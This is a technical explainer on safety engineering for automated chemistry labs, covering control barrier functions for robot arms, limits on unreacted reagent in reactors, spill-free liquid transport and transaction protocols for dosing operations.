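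*Safe-SDL* has this problem because it gives motor torque as an example of a robot arm's control input, but its barrier condition includes only the first derivative of h. An engineer who applied this condition to a position limit would get a filter that does not restrict the torque. The preprint does mention that the inputs must have "sufficient influence" on the variables that matter for safety, but here the torque's influence appears only in the second derivative of h.

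High-order barrier functions solve the problem by adding a step. Nguyen and Sreenath introduced a version called the exponential control barrier function in 2016, which the 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues explains. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, generalised it to other choices of α. (The relative degree is the number of times one must differentiate h before the command appears.) For the arm, one first defines a new function from the old condition:

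h₁ = ḣ + γ₁h = γ₁(d − 0.05) − v

This is positive when the arm is moving slowly enough for its position. Because it contains v, its own rate of change contains the command. The filter then enforces ḣ₁ ≥ −γ₂h₁, which works out as:

u ≤ γ₁γ₂(d − 0.05) − (γ₁ + γ₂)v

With both constants at 2, an arm 25 cm from the door and moving at 0.4 m/s gets u ≤ −0.8, so it must brake at 0.8 m/s², just as the speed-controlled arm does. At 0.3 m/s in the same position, it must already brake gently, at 0.4 m/s².

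The guarantee is also narrower. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the system is guaranteed to stay only within the intersection of the sets that the functions define, so the arm must start with both h and h₁ at zero or above. If it starts 15 cm from the door at 0.4 m/s, h is positive but h₁ is −0.2. The formula then requires braking at 1.2 m/s², which is more than the filter may use.

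Limits on force create a more general difficulty. In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues warn that their construction for higher relative degrees may fail when inputs are limited, and they call the design of barriers for that case an open question. Xiao and Belta propose penalising the α functions when they conflict with the limits. For the arm, this means using smaller γ₁ and γ₂, so that braking starts earlier.

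Another approach is to build the braking limit into h. The 2019 survey describes how to choose a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and define h as the smallest margin the system would have during that manoeuvre. If the arm brakes at 1 m/s², then h = d − 0.05 − v²/2, which has the same form as the safe set derived from the stopping distance in the previous section. At 25 cm it would allow 0.63 m/s, compared with 0.40 m/s for the high-order barrier, and the way h is defined ensures that the required braking is available. For an arm with many joints, though, engineers may have to simulate the manoeuvre to find h, and the calculation becomes harder as the number of state variables grows.

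The way an engineer writes a limit can also cause problems. *Rectified Control Barrier Functions for High-Order Safety Constraints* (2024) gives an example in which the command's influence is proportional to the position x and so disappears at x = 0. Suppose that an arm on a bench must stay within 20 cm of the midpoint between two walls, and the engineer combines both limits into h = 0.04 − x². With both constants at 2, no force can satisfy the high-order condition when the arm passes the midpoint at 0.4 m/s, even though it is then as far from both walls as it can be. If the engineer writes a separate barrier for each wall, both conditions can be satisfied, and the filter applies 0.8 m/s² of braking.

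### Delays and position errors

The theorem assumes that the filter observes and corrects the arm continuously, but a computer does so at intervals. Between updates, the arm follows the last command. If the interval is Δ seconds and the arm moves at the maximum permitted speed, its margin shrinks from h to (1 − γΔ)h by the next update. The arm therefore stays in the safe set as long as γΔ is no more than 1. With γ = 2 and an update every 25 milliseconds, γΔ is 0.05. If a slow computer took one second per update, an arm 25 cm from the glass and moving at its permitted 0.4 m/s would hit the glass before the next correction.

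Delay adds to the problem because the filter works from an old position. To compensate, the filter can predict where the arm will be when the command takes effect, or subtract from h the centimetre that the arm covers at full speed during its controller's reaction time. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, cite a fuller treatment of sampling and delayed inputs by Singletary, Chen and Ames. *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that real commands are discrete and offers its transactional protocol as the answer, but that protocol governs whole operations, so the filter still needs its own allowance for what happens between updates.

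Even a current measurement may be wrong. Dean and colleagues deal with this by making the barrier condition stricter in proportion to ε, the largest possible error in the estimated state. They prove that the system stays in the safe set if the filter satisfies the stricter condition and the error never exceeds ε. For the speed-controlled arm, their formula reduces to a simple rule:

u ≤ γ(ĥ − ε)

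Here ĥ is the margin that the filter calculates from the estimated position. If joint sensors locate the vial to within half a centimetre, the permitted speed at an estimated 25 cm falls from 0.40 to 0.39 m/s. If a camera can be wrong by 5 cm, the permitted speed falls to 0.30 m/s and the arm stops at an estimated 10 cm from the glass. In more complicated systems, an error in the estimated state also makes the effect of a command uncertain, so the formula also penalises large commands.

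The paper's only tests were simulations of a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. When the measured tilt was wrong by a constant amount, the vehicle left its safe set with a standard filter but stayed inside it with the robust filter. The same happened when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the tilt and position. The largest error with the robust filter in that second test was 0.201, just above the 0.2 that the filter allowed for, so the test did not quite meet the theorem's condition, although the vehicle stayed safe.

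That small discrepancy illustrates the main difficulty, finding a trustworthy ε. Dean and colleagues observe that machine-learning research usually focuses on average error, while the guarantee depends on a bound on the worst-case error. Some errors have no useful upper bound. If a camera mistakes a closed glass door for an open one, the estimated distance to the nearest obstacle may be wrong by the depth of the balance. A switch that detects whether the door is open is a better remedy than a larger ε.

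### Conflicting limits and arms that get stuck

Even when each limit has a valid barrier function, there may be no command that satisfies them all. Suppose the vial is 7 cm from the balance door, so that with γ = 2 it may approach at no more than 0.04 m/s. Behind the arm, the lid of another instrument, 8 cm away, starts to open towards it at 0.3 m/s. The arm must also stay 5 cm from the lid, so it has to move towards the door at 0.24 m/s or more. No speed meets both conditions, so the quadratic program has no solution.

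Designers choose what the software does next, and some choices are poor ones for a laboratory. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that logs the failure and carries out the original, unfiltered command. That may be tolerable in a research prototype, but on a chemistry bench it would remove the protection in the situations that are hardest to handle.

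A common alternative is to add a slack variable, which lets the program break a limit slightly in exchange for a large penalty. The effect on safety depends on which limit gets the slack. For cruise control, Ames and colleagues relax the goal of reaching the chosen speed but never the safe distance. Dean and colleagues describe relaxing the safety condition itself, and acknowledge that the resulting controller may violate it. Brunke and colleagues relax the rule that keeps a cup upright, so their filter discourages tilting but doesn't forbid it. A laboratory would have to decide in advance which of its limits may be broken.

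The backup manoeuvre is a stronger remedy when the obstacles are fixed. If the engineer derives the barrier for every obstacle from the same manoeuvre, such as full braking, that manoeuvre satisfies all the conditions at once, so the program always has a solution. Braking does not solve the problem of the opening lid, because it does not move the arm out of the way. The laboratory has to prevent that conflict, for instance by reserving the space around the arm before it moves and keeping the lid closed until the arm has left.

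The opposite problem is an arm that is safe but stuck. Suppose a bottle stands directly between the arm and its destination, and the planner keeps commanding the arm straight ahead. As the arm nears the bottle, the filter slows it until the safe command closest to the planner's is not to move at all. There may be room to go round, but the filter only adjusts the present command and does not plan a route. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) analyses this problem mathematically. An asymptotically stable equilibrium is a resting point to which the system returns after a small push, so waiting or nudging the arm may not free it.

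The usual remedy is to ask the planner for a new route. The software can do this, and report the obstacle, when the arm has made no progress for a few seconds while the filter is changing its commands. A time limit is also useful because solvent may evaporate if the arm waits indefinitely with an open vial.

### Experiments with real arms

Brunke and colleagues tested whether a filter could enforce common-sense rules as well as prevent collisions. Their system scanned a table with a depth camera and asked a language model, GPT-4o, which positions would be unsafe for the object the robot was holding. A cup of water, for example, should not pass above a laptop. The software then drew a barrier around the laptop and the space above it. A person steered a Franka robot arm by remote control, and the filter corrected the commands 45 times a second.

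The researchers recorded 40 trajectories for each method, covering eight combinations of objects and scenes. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the unfiltered arm broke at least one rule 59 percent of the time. A filter that accounted only for collisions reduced this to 42 percent. With the full filter, the arm broke no rules in this or any other combination. In a smaller test, operators moving bottles completed 132 tasks an hour with the filter and 120 without it.

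The zero shows that the filter enforced the rules it had, not that the rules were right. On a separate list of more than 50 rules, the language model found 99 percent of the rules it should have, but only 60 percent of those it proposed were correct. Missing rules are the more dangerous error, because unnecessary ones mainly restrict the robot. The researchers had also adjusted their prompt until it performed well on that list, so the model might do worse on new objects. The scenes were also static except for the object the robot was carrying.

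Agarwal studied a harder case, in which the obstacle moves and an AI system controls the arm. The system was π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The filter represented the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids and kept them away from another ellipsoid around the obstacle. It took about 2 milliseconds per correction, while the neural network took 177 milliseconds per batch of ten commands.

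In simulation, the robot moved the obstacle by more than 1 mm in 66 percent of runs without the filter and 27 percent with it. Runs with recorded contact fell from 54 to 13 percent. With AEGIS, an earlier filter from *VLSA* (2025) that protects only around the gripper, the robot moved the obstacle in 36 percent of runs in the same tests. In a physical test, a person carried the obstacle across the path of a small robot arm while the arm did four placement tasks. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. These results are encouraging, but there were too few runs to give a reliable rate.

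In one simulated condition, the filtered robot still disturbed the obstacle in 22 percent of runs. Giving the filter the obstacle's exact shape and movement reduced this only to 18 percent, so better cameras would not have prevented most of the failures. The filter did not cover the elbow or upper arm, predicted the motion of the other links only approximately, and did not account for the obstacle's speed between updates. Any of these could have contributed. In 6 of 624 runs, the system also misidentified the obstacle and protected a different object, which the overall rate does not show.

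With static obstacles, the robot completed about 60 percent of its tasks with or without the filter, but the filter raised the share of runs in which it avoided the obstacle and still failed the task from 1.5 to 22 percent. Agarwal suggests that the robot can have trouble recovering when it needs a new route because the network does not receive the filter's corrections within each batch of commands. Sending those corrections back to the network would be a sensible first improvement for a laboratory too.

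Neither experiment took place in a laboratory. Brunke and colleagues worked at a table and in a kitchen, and Agarwal's physical tasks included putting a sugar cube in a cup. A laboratory bench would be easier in some ways, since the balance stays in a known place and a switch can detect whether its doors are open. But both systems relied on depth cameras, which often misread clear glass, and many of the objects a laboratory arm has to avoid are made of it.

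## Barrier functions for heat, reagents and open liquids

Unlike an arm, which stays where it is once it has braked, a reaction can go on heating itself after the pump has stopped. A reactor's safety function therefore has to include the heat that the chemicals have yet to release. Liquid in an open vial also keeps moving after the arm has halted.

### Unreacted reagent as stored heat

Suppose a recipe on the invented bench calls for 75 mL of reagent, and each millilitre warms the contents by 2 °C if no heat escapes. If the planner adds it all at once at 60 °C, the temperature could then rise by 150 °C, to 210 °C.

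An engineer who copied the arm's barrier might choose h = 100 − T, the distance to the temperature limit. Just after the addition, when almost nothing has reacted, this function still shows a margin of 40 °C. By the time the margin shrinks, the reagent is in the reactor and the pump cannot take it out again. A better choice is:

h(x) = 100 − T − 150X

X is the fraction of the full charge that is in the reactor but unreacted. T + 150X is the temperature the contents would reach if they lost no heat and all of that reagent reacted.

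| Unreacted reagent at 60 °C | X | Worst-case temperature | 100 − T | 100 − T − 150X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 °C | 40 | 40 |
| 15 mL | 0.20 | 90 °C | 40 | 10 |
| 20 mL | about 0.27 | 100 °C | 40 | 0 |
| 30 mL | 0.40 | 120 °C | 40 | −20 |
| 75 mL | 1.00 | 210 °C | 40 | −110 |

In the written domain, T + 2r must not exceed 90 °C, where r is the volume of unreacted reagent in millilitres. This rule is the same function with a 10 °C safety margin.

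Process-safety engineers have used the calculation for decades. They call the build-up of unreacted reagent "accumulation" and the worst-case temperature the "maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction" (MTSR). Masaryk University (2020) teaches that the MTSR is the process temperature plus the accumulated fraction times the adiabatic temperature rise (the rise from a complete reaction with no heat loss). *The Use of On-line Calorimetry in the Optimisation of Isothermal Semi-Batch Reactors* (Ubrich, Srinivasan and colleagues) distinguishes the value at each moment, T_cf, from the MTSR, which is its peak over the whole batch. The bench's barrier is 100 minus T_cf.

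### Why stopping the feed is enough

A simple model of the dosed reaction has two equations:

Ẋ = F − R

Ṫ = 150R − k(T − T_j)

F is the rate at which the pump adds reagent and R is the rate at which it reacts, both as fractions of the full charge per minute. T_j is the temperature of the jacket, and k measures how readily heat passes through the reactor wall. As with T + 2r, the reaction itself leaves the sum unchanged, so R cancels out of the rate of change of h:

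ḣ = k(T − T_j) − 150F

The filter therefore doesn't need the reaction rate, which chemists rarely know for a new reaction. When the pump stops, F is zero and h cannot fall as long as the jacket is no hotter than the contents. If the cooling fails completely, the first term disappears too and h stays constant.

With h = 100 − T, the pump's command does not appear in the first derivative of h. The same problem arises when an arm is controlled by torque. A filter built on this function could only command more cooling, which may already be at full power or broken.

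Since the cooling might fail at any moment, the filter should assume there is no cooling. The barrier condition, which limits how fast h may fall, then becomes F ≤ γh/150. With γ = 0.5 per minute, an empty reactor at 60 °C may receive 10 mL of reagent per minute, and one with 15 mL unreacted may receive 2.5 mL per minute. A pump stops immediately, so γ can be fairly high, but the team must allow for liquid left in the tubing. If 1 mL drips in after the pump stops, the worst-case temperature rises by 2 °C.

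This works only if the pump controls a reagent that the reaction uses up. In *Safe-SDL*'s example, slowing the addition of a catalyst averts a runaway, but a reaction does not consume its catalyst. If the reactants are already in the vessel, it already holds all the energy they can release as heat. Adding the catalyst slowly then helps only while the cooling works, and stopping the addition halfway may not stop the reaction.

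### What the calculation takes for granted

The formula includes the heat of only one reaction. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical reference, defines the MTSR the same way but adds the condition that the feed stops immediately. Industria Química notes that the rise to this temperature is often moderate and would do little harm by itself, but that it can start side reactions, which may include a decomposition that releases much more heat. The 100 °C limit is therefore useful only if chemists have checked that the mixture is stable at that temperature for as long as it might stay there.

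The filter also needs an accurate value for the heat of the main reaction. Ubrich and colleagues measured the heat released when propionic anhydride and 2-butanol form an ester, and their raw data gave 52.5 kJ per mole. However, the reaction was only 90 percent complete after 20 hours, and mixing the liquids had absorbed some heat. Correcting for both raised the figure to 62.5 kJ per mole. The same percentage error on the bench would make the filter use a temperature rise of 126 °C instead of the true 150 °C. It would then allow X to reach 0.32 at 60 °C, and the true worst case would be about 108 °C.

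The volume of liquid matters too, because the same heat warms a smaller volume more. Ubrich and colleagues divide the heat by the current volume in the reactor. The bench's fixed figure of 2 °C per millilitre is safe only if the team calculated it for the start of the addition, when the volume is smallest.

An accident at a British dye factory in 1996 shows how the condition on the jacket can fail, even though a jacket that is cooling a reaction is colder than the contents. Workers there added nitrosyl sulfuric acid to a reactor that should have stayed between 30 and 40 °C, a process that had run safely for hundreds of batches. According to *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2021), the batch overheated to almost 50 °C, so they stopped the feed, cooled the reactor to 25 °C and resumed the addition. By the end of the feed, the available cooling could no longer control the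 temperature, and the reactor exploded. This probably happened because the reaction ran too slowly at 25 °C and the acid accumulated. A barrier on present temperature would have treated the colder reactor as safer.

The improved barrier alone would not be enough in such a case. At 25 °C it lets X rise to 0.50, because cold contents can absorb more heat before they reach 100 °C. If little has reacted and the jacket then warms the mixture back to 60 °C, the worst-case temperature rises from 100 to 135 °C. The filter must therefore limit both the pump and the jacket's heating. The team could also forbid dosing below, say, 55 °C, where the reaction may be too slow to consume the reagent as fast as the pump adds it.

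Running a reaction at a lower temperature can raise its maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR). If cooling fails, the temperature rises from a lower starting point, but more unreacted reagent is left to release heat, and either effect may be larger. Guo, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Insights into maximum temperature of synthesis reactions in isothermal homogeneous semibatch reactors*, found that a graph of MTSR against process temperature tends to be S-shaped for slow or strongly heat-releasing reactions. A planner that lowers the temperature as a precaution may therefore make a cooling failure more dangerous.

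### Controllers tested on reactors

Around 2000, Ubrich and colleagues applied this limit in a reaction calorimeter, a laboratory reactor that measures the heat its contents release. It held less than a litre of liquid at 70 °C. Every eight seconds a computer calculated the heat released so far, the amount of unreacted reagent and T_cf. If T_cf came within 1 °C of the limit of about 132 °C, the computer stopped the pump.

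This on-off rule is cruder than a control barrier function, but it protects the same set of states and needs no model of the reaction rate. The calculated T_cf stayed at the limit as long as there was enough unreacted material to reach it. The method converted 20 percent more of the starting material than the fastest constant feed that stayed within the limit, because a constant feed has to be slow enough for the worst moment of the batch, while the controlled feed can speed up afterwards.

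In a companion experiment, reported in *Optimal Feed Profile for a Second Order Reaction in a Semi-Batch Reactor*, the same group calculated the whole feed schedule in advance and ran it without feedback. In simulations, a reaction 5 percent slower than expected raised the peak worst-case temperature from 132 to 136 °C, and a 5 percent overdose in the first stage raised it to 135.5 °C. The researchers therefore planned for a peak of 127 °C, and the worst-case temperature stayed below 132 °C in the run on the real reactor. The temperatures in both experiments are calculated values that the reactor would have reached only if cooling had failed. The reaction was also slow, so the computer had far more time to respond than it would have with a vigorous one.

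X is the hardest quantity to obtain because it is the difference between the reagent dosed and the reagent that has reacted, and a small percentage error in either can cause a large percentage error in X. Ubrich and colleagues expect calorimetry to be wrong by about 10 percent on industrial equipment. Suppose the bench's pump has delivered all 75 mL and the software estimates from the heat released that 60 mL has reacted. It then calculates that 15 mL is unreacted and that the worst case is 90 °C. If only 54 mL has reacted, the reactor holds 21 mL of unreacted reagent and the worst case is 102 °C, which is 12 °C higher and exceeds the 10 °C reserve. The estimate is most reliable early in the addition, when little reagent has reacted.

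A laboratory can lower the limit as the batch proceeds, or pause until other measurements confirm the estimate. The companion experiment used an infrared probe to track the chemical composition. A laboratory can also use an observer, which is software that uses a model to infer unmeasured quantities from measured ones. *Functional Observers with Linear Error Dynamics for Nonlinear Systems* (2021) applies one to a reactor in which hydrogen peroxide oxidises a pyridine compound, but only in simulation.

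More recent work uses model predictive control, in which software plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and replans from new measurements. *Control Lyapunov-Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control for Stochastic Nonlinear Affine Systems* (2022) gives a general theory for combining this method with a barrier when random disturbances act on the system. For a reactor, a simpler approach is to limit the worst-case temperature in every plan.

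*Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Tan, Mitsos and Cramer, 2026) does this for a simulated reactor that makes a polymer. The controller had to hold the contents within 2 °C of 90 °C and keep the cooling-failure temperature below 109 °C. It planned ten minutes ahead and adjusted the feed and two cooling systems every 50 seconds. It started without a chemical model and learned a Gaussian process from the records of one batch run under a conventional controller, adding data after each further batch. The Gaussian process attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

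When the task was to make as much polymer as possible, a version that ignored this uncertainty severely broke both the quality and the safety limits in its first batch. Large violations continued for several batches, even after the controller had data from its earlier violations. A version that kept enough margin for each prediction to satisfy the limits with 95 percent probability broke no limit in its first batch in any of 20 simulations. It made much less polymer at first, but by the eighth batch it made 17 times as much as the conventional controller, which had a different goal.

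The cautious version still had violations in later batches, though they were ten to a hundred times smaller. The software used slack variables for some limits, which allowed it to exceed them. The results also assume that the controller repeats the same process. A self-driving laboratory may change the recipe every time, so each run could be a first batch, and the controller would always need to account for uncertainty.

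### Carrying an open liquid

When a robot arm carrying an open liquid speeds up or brakes, the liquid's surface tilts. For a steady acceleration a, the angle from horizontal is arctan(a/g), where g is 9.8 m/s². Braking at 1 m/s² tilts the surface by about 6°, and braking at 2 m/s² tilts it by nearly 12°. A sudden change in acceleration makes the liquid swing past that angle, to as much as twice the tilt if nothing damps the motion. Repeated small jerks can build up a larger wave if they match the liquid's natural frequency.

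Whether the liquid spills depends on the space below the rim. In a cylinder of radius R, with the rim a height s above the resting surface, liquid reaches the rim when the angle β between the surface and its normal position in the vessel equals arctan(s/R). This gives a safety function:

h(x) = arctan(s/R) − β

If the bench's 20 mL vials have an inner radius of 12.5 mm, a vial holding 15 mL has its rim about 1 cm above the liquid. The limit is then 39°, well above the 23° swing that emergency braking at 2 m/s² might cause. With 19 mL, the rim is only 2 mm above the liquid and the limit is 9°, so even the filter's ordinary braking at 1 m/s² could cause a spill if it began abruptly. The braking limits are therefore safe only because the domain also limits how full the vials can be.

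Tilting the vessel also changes β. A gripper that tips a stationary vial by 10° uses up 10° of the limit. During acceleration, however, tipping the vial in the right direction can keep the liquid's surface in line with the vessel. *Geometric Slosh-Free Tracking for Robotic Manipulators* (2024) calculates the right tilt by treating the cup as a quadrotor drone, which also has to lean to accelerate sideways. A Franka robot arm carried a cup of water along a loop in 3.75 seconds and a more complicated curve in 4.5 seconds without spilling.

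To predict sloshing, researchers often replace the liquid with a pendulum of length l. For small angles and a level vessel moving in a straight line:

β̈ = (a − gβ)/l

The command a affects the second derivative of β, so the basic barrier condition does not work here either. A filter could use a high-order barrier, but predictive control is a natural alternative because it can plan the whole swing of the liquid.

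Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, limited how far a liquid's surface tilts during a sudden stop, the case that matters most for safety. Their software looked two seconds ahead and replanned 20 times a second. They tested it on a Franka arm carrying water in a cylinder 80 mm wide, with the tilt limit set at 5°, and compared it with a controller that braked smoothly but ignored the liquid. At one point in the motion, where the arm was moving at about half a metre per second, the comparison controller stopped in about 0.7 seconds and let the surface tilt by 21 to 26°. The new method took about one second and kept the tilt between 5.0 and 5.9°. At another point, both methods stopped in about 0.7 seconds, but the tilt was 8 to 10° with the comparison controller and 5.0 to 6.2° with the new method.

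These are large improvements, but the tilt exceeded the limit in four of the six tests. The software allows some slack in the limit, and the model slightly underestimated the movement of shallow water. When the researchers deliberately made the pendulum 50 percent too long, the tilt reached 7.7°. A laboratory should therefore set the limit a few degrees below the angle at which liquid reaches the rim.

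The model would also be harder to apply to the bench's vials, which are so narrow that they correspond to a pendulum about 7 mm long. Hynninen and Kyrki excluded lengths of 10 mm or less from their main simulation because the software needed an extra term to prevent oscillation. Their equations also assume small angles, so they suit vessels filled nearly to the brim better than a vial with a 39° limit.

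The method also assumes that the arm can move in any direction while it stops, which is not true beside the glass door of a balance. An arm that slows steadily from 0.4 m/s travels 14 cm if it stops in 0.7 seconds and 20 cm if it stops in one second. If a gentle stop needs the longer distance, the collision barrier has to allow for it. Otherwise, the arm may reach a position where it can avoid hitting the glass or spilling the liquid, but not both.

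*Optimal Feed-Forward Control for Robotic Transportation of Solid and Liquid Materials* (2023) considers a vessel resting on a tray, where the robot must keep the vessel from sliding and the liquid from sloshing. *Clutter-Aware Spill-Free Liquid Transport via Learned Dynamics* (Abderezaei, Pasricha and colleagues, 2024) allows larger tilts so that an arm can get around obstacles. A neural network classifies each planned movement as spill-free or not before the arm carries it out. In tests with real containers of several shapes and fill levels, the range of solutions was at least three times as large as with an earlier method. But a classifier can misclassify movements of an unfamiliar vessel or liquid, and its output does not bound the error as a barrier with a sound model would.

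### Hazards with no usable barrier

A barrier function needs a measurement of the hazard and an action that can prevent it in time. The bench cannot detect the wrong liquid in a bottle with the expected label, and flash Joule heating may finish within milliseconds, before a filter can act. If the heating takes 10 milliseconds and the filter updates every 25 milliseconds, the sample can be cold at one update and past its temperature limit at the next.

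*Safe-SDL* suggests combining a barrier with continuous measurement of the light that a hot sample emits. A fast sensor would help with slower high-temperature processes, but the equipment must also interrupt the current quickly enough, and doing so doesn't remove the heat already in the sample. For very fast processes, *Safe-SDL* recommends designs that limit the possible harm without relying on active control. One design limits the total energy available. For example, if capacitors supply the current, the team can choose ones whose full discharge releases no more energy than the chamber can withstand. Another includes enough thermal mass (material that absorbs heat) to keep the temperature within the equipment's limits even if the cooling fails completely. Filling the chamber with an inert gas prevents hot material from burning.

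The same approach can protect the invented reactor from faults in the filter. If the dosing syringe holds only 15 mL, a pump that sticks on cannot add more than that, and a reactor running at 60 °C would reach 90 °C at worst. This works only if nobody refills the syringe until the previous dose has reacted. The small syringe also slows the work, since a 75 mL addition needs five fillings.

The usual passive devices for limiting pressure are relief valves, which open above a set pressure, and rupture disks, which burst. They need no software or electricity, so they still work when the control system has failed. Engineers size them for the worst overpressure they consider credible, which depends on the chemicals and amounts in the vessel. If a planner switches to a reaction that produces gas much faster, a correctly installed valve could be too small. An open valve also releases the vessel's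 contents, so if these are toxic or flammable, they need to be piped somewhere that can contain them.

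## Running each physical operation as a transaction

The reactor's filter relies on the record of how much reagent the pump has delivered. If that record is 3 mL too low, the worst-case temperature is 6 °C higher than the filter calculates. Such errors can arise when a pump stops halfway, when two programs use the same equipment, or when software repeats a command that has already been carried out. Banks and airlines use transactions to deal with similar problems in their records.

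### What a transaction guarantees in a database

A bank transfer takes money out of one account and puts it into another. If the computer crashes between the two changes, the money disappears from the records. A transaction groups the changes, so the database ends up with both of them or neither.

Database engineers abbreviate the guarantees as ACID. Atomicity means either every change in the group takes effect or none does. Consistency means the result obeys the database's rules, such as a rule that a transfer must leave the total amount of money unchanged. Isolation keeps other transactions from using half-finished changes. Durability means the result survives a crash once the database has committed the transaction, which means declaring it complete.

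Most databases provide these guarantees with a log and locks. The log holds the old and new values of each item, so after a failure the software can restore the old values (a rollback) or reapply the new ones. A lock reserves an item for one transaction and makes the others wait.

Rollback works only if the computer can write the old value back. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, uses the term "real" for actions that nobody can undo, such as operations on cash dispensers and aeroplane wings. His solution is to postpone them, so the database commits the transaction before it tells the machine to pay out the cash. Each postponed action carries a number, so the system can repeat its instructions after a crash without paying twice.

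A laboratory can rarely postpone its physical actions in this way. The system cannot check whether a dose has succeeded until the pump has run, so it has to act first and commit afterwards. Gray was not sure that transactions would work outside data processing.

### Two protocols called CRUTD

*UniLabOS* (2025), by researchers at DP Technology and several Chinese universities and institutes, describes the operating system of the same name. The system represents the laboratory as a tree in which rooms contain benches, benches contain devices, and devices contain vials. A separate "physical graph" records which vessels are connected by tubing and which places a robot can reach.

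Programmers often divide database work into four operations: create, read, update and delete (CRUD). UniLabOS adds a fifth, transfer, because moving a liquid changes the real laboratory as well as the record. *Safe-SDL* uses the same five initials for the phases of a safety check.

| Letter | UniLabOS | Safe-SDL |
|---|---|---|
| C | Create: add an item, such as a new bottle, to the record | Create: submit and log a request |
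| R | Read: look up a state without changing it | Read: lock the equipment and take a snapshot of the sensor readings |
| U | Update: change a property, such as a temperature setting | Undergo: simulate the operation |
| T | Transfer: move material to another container or place | Test: check the simulated course against the limits |
| D | Delete: retire an item from use but keep its history | Do: carry out the operation, and then confirm the result |

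The UniLabOS letters stand for five kinds of operation that a laboratory can use in any order, whereas the Safe-SDL letters stand for successive phases of a single operation. One UniLabOS transfer could therefore go through all the Safe-SDL phases. *Safe-SDL* obscures this difference by presenting UniLabOS as an implementation of the Safe-SDL protocol.

A transfer in UniLabOS has two stages. The host, a computer that coordinates the local devices, first checks that the physical graph contains a route, that the move respects the constraints on the containers, and that no other job has locked the equipment. The devices then carry out the move and report that they have finished, and a sensor or camera checks the result "where available". The host records the material in its new place only after these steps. If the check fails, the host rolls back the record and issues an error message.

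UniLabOS mainly keeps the record consistent with the actual state of the laboratory, while Safe-SDL mainly controls whether an action may proceed. They overlap, since UniLabOS can simulate a movement before sending the command and Safe-SDL checks the result afterwards. A laboratory needs both, because a safety test based on a wrong record can approve a dangerous dose, and an accurate record alone doesn't stop a robot from dispensing one.

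### Dosing 5 mL of reagent, phase by phase

Suppose the reactor on the invented bench contains 170 mL of liquid at 60 °C, including 8 mL of unreacted reagent. The planner proposes adding 5 mL from a bottle that holds 200 mL. The pump delivers 2 mL a minute, so the dose takes 2.5 minutes. The bottle and the reactor stand on scales, and the reagent weighs 1 g per millilitre. For simplicity, assume that no reagent reacts during the dose.

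| Phase | What happens on the bench | What goes into the log |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The planner requests 5 mL | The request, its number and the planner's reasons |
| Read | The system locks the reactor, pump and bottle, then reads the sensors | 60 °C, 8 mL unreacted, 170 mL in total, coolant and stirrer running |
| Undergo | The digital twin simulates the dose | The predicted course of the temperature and volume |
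| Test | The software compares the prediction with the limits | Worst case 60 + 2 × 13 = 86 °C (limit 90 °C); volume 175 mL (limit 200 mL) |
| Do | The pump runs, and the filter limits its rate | Pump and temperature readings |
| Confirm | The scales show that 5 g has left the bottle and entered the reactor | Reactor 175 mL, bottle 195 mL, locks released |

Something can go wrong in every phase. At the start, the network may lose the reply to the planner's request, causing the planner to submit the request again. The test would at first reject a second 5 mL, because the worst-case temperature would be 96 °C, but would allow it once enough reagent had reacted and the reactor had cooled. The batch would then contain 5 mL too much reagent. If both requests carry the same number, the system can recognise the second as a duplicate.

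The device that carries out a command must also store the command's number. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026), a paper on software agents, points out that an error message does not prove that nothing happened, and that the sender's copy of a request cannot replace a missing record at the receiving end. An older pump may accept the command "deliver 5 mL" but keep no record of past commands. With such a pump, the software should measure how much liquid has arrived before it tries again.

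In the Read phase, a sensor reading may be out of date. Suppose the probe's software froze ten minutes ago and still reports 60 °C, but the jacket has since warmed the contents to 66 °C. The system calculates a worst case of 86 °C and approves the dose, although the true worst case is 92 °C. Each reading therefore needs a time stamp and a maximum age. The stamp should come from the sensor, because a program that forwards a frozen value may give it a new time. If the jacket can warm the contents by at most 3 °C a minute, it can add no more than 0.5 °C in the ten seconds after a reading.

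The reactor may also be busy, perhaps because the arm is taking a sample from it. The dosing job then waits for the lock, and the system should read the sensors after obtaining it. Two jobs can also deadlock. If the dosing job has locked the reactor and needs the pump, while a cleaning job has locked the pump and needs the reactor, neither can continue. Gray explains that databases detect a deadlock by setting a time limit or searching for a cycle of waiting jobs, and then abort one of the jobs. Aborting a laboratory job is harmless as long as it has not moved any liquid, so each job should obtain all its locks before it starts.

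If the simulation crashes or runs out of time, the system should refuse the operation, because the simulation may have stopped just before a dangerous step. The next section covers how accurate the predictions are when the simulation does finish.

A failed test has the least serious consequences because nothing has moved yet. If the reactor already held 11 mL of unreacted reagent, another 5 mL would raise the worst-case temperature to 92 °C, above the limit. The system would reject the request, release the locks and give the planner the reason. The planner could then wait or request 4 mL, which would bring the worst case exactly to the limit.

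The Do phase is harder because the pump may stop after 3 mL. The operation is then incomplete but has already changed the reactor's contents, whereas a database transaction either completes or leaves the data unchanged.

In the last phase, a sensor may confirm a result that did not happen. A pump's controller typically counts the turns of its motor, so it can report 5 mL even if 2 mL of that was an air bubble. If a valve leaks, liquid may keep flowing after the count has stopped, and the reactor may receive 8 mL instead of 5 mL. The worst-case temperature is then 92 °C, although the record shows 86 °C. A second reading from the same controller would not reveal either error, but the scales under the bottle and the reactor would, because they measure how much left one and reached the other. A difference between those amounts may also indicate a leak. *Safe-SDL* recommends requiring agreement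 between independent sensors, whereas UniLabOS may have only the device's own report where no other sensor is available.

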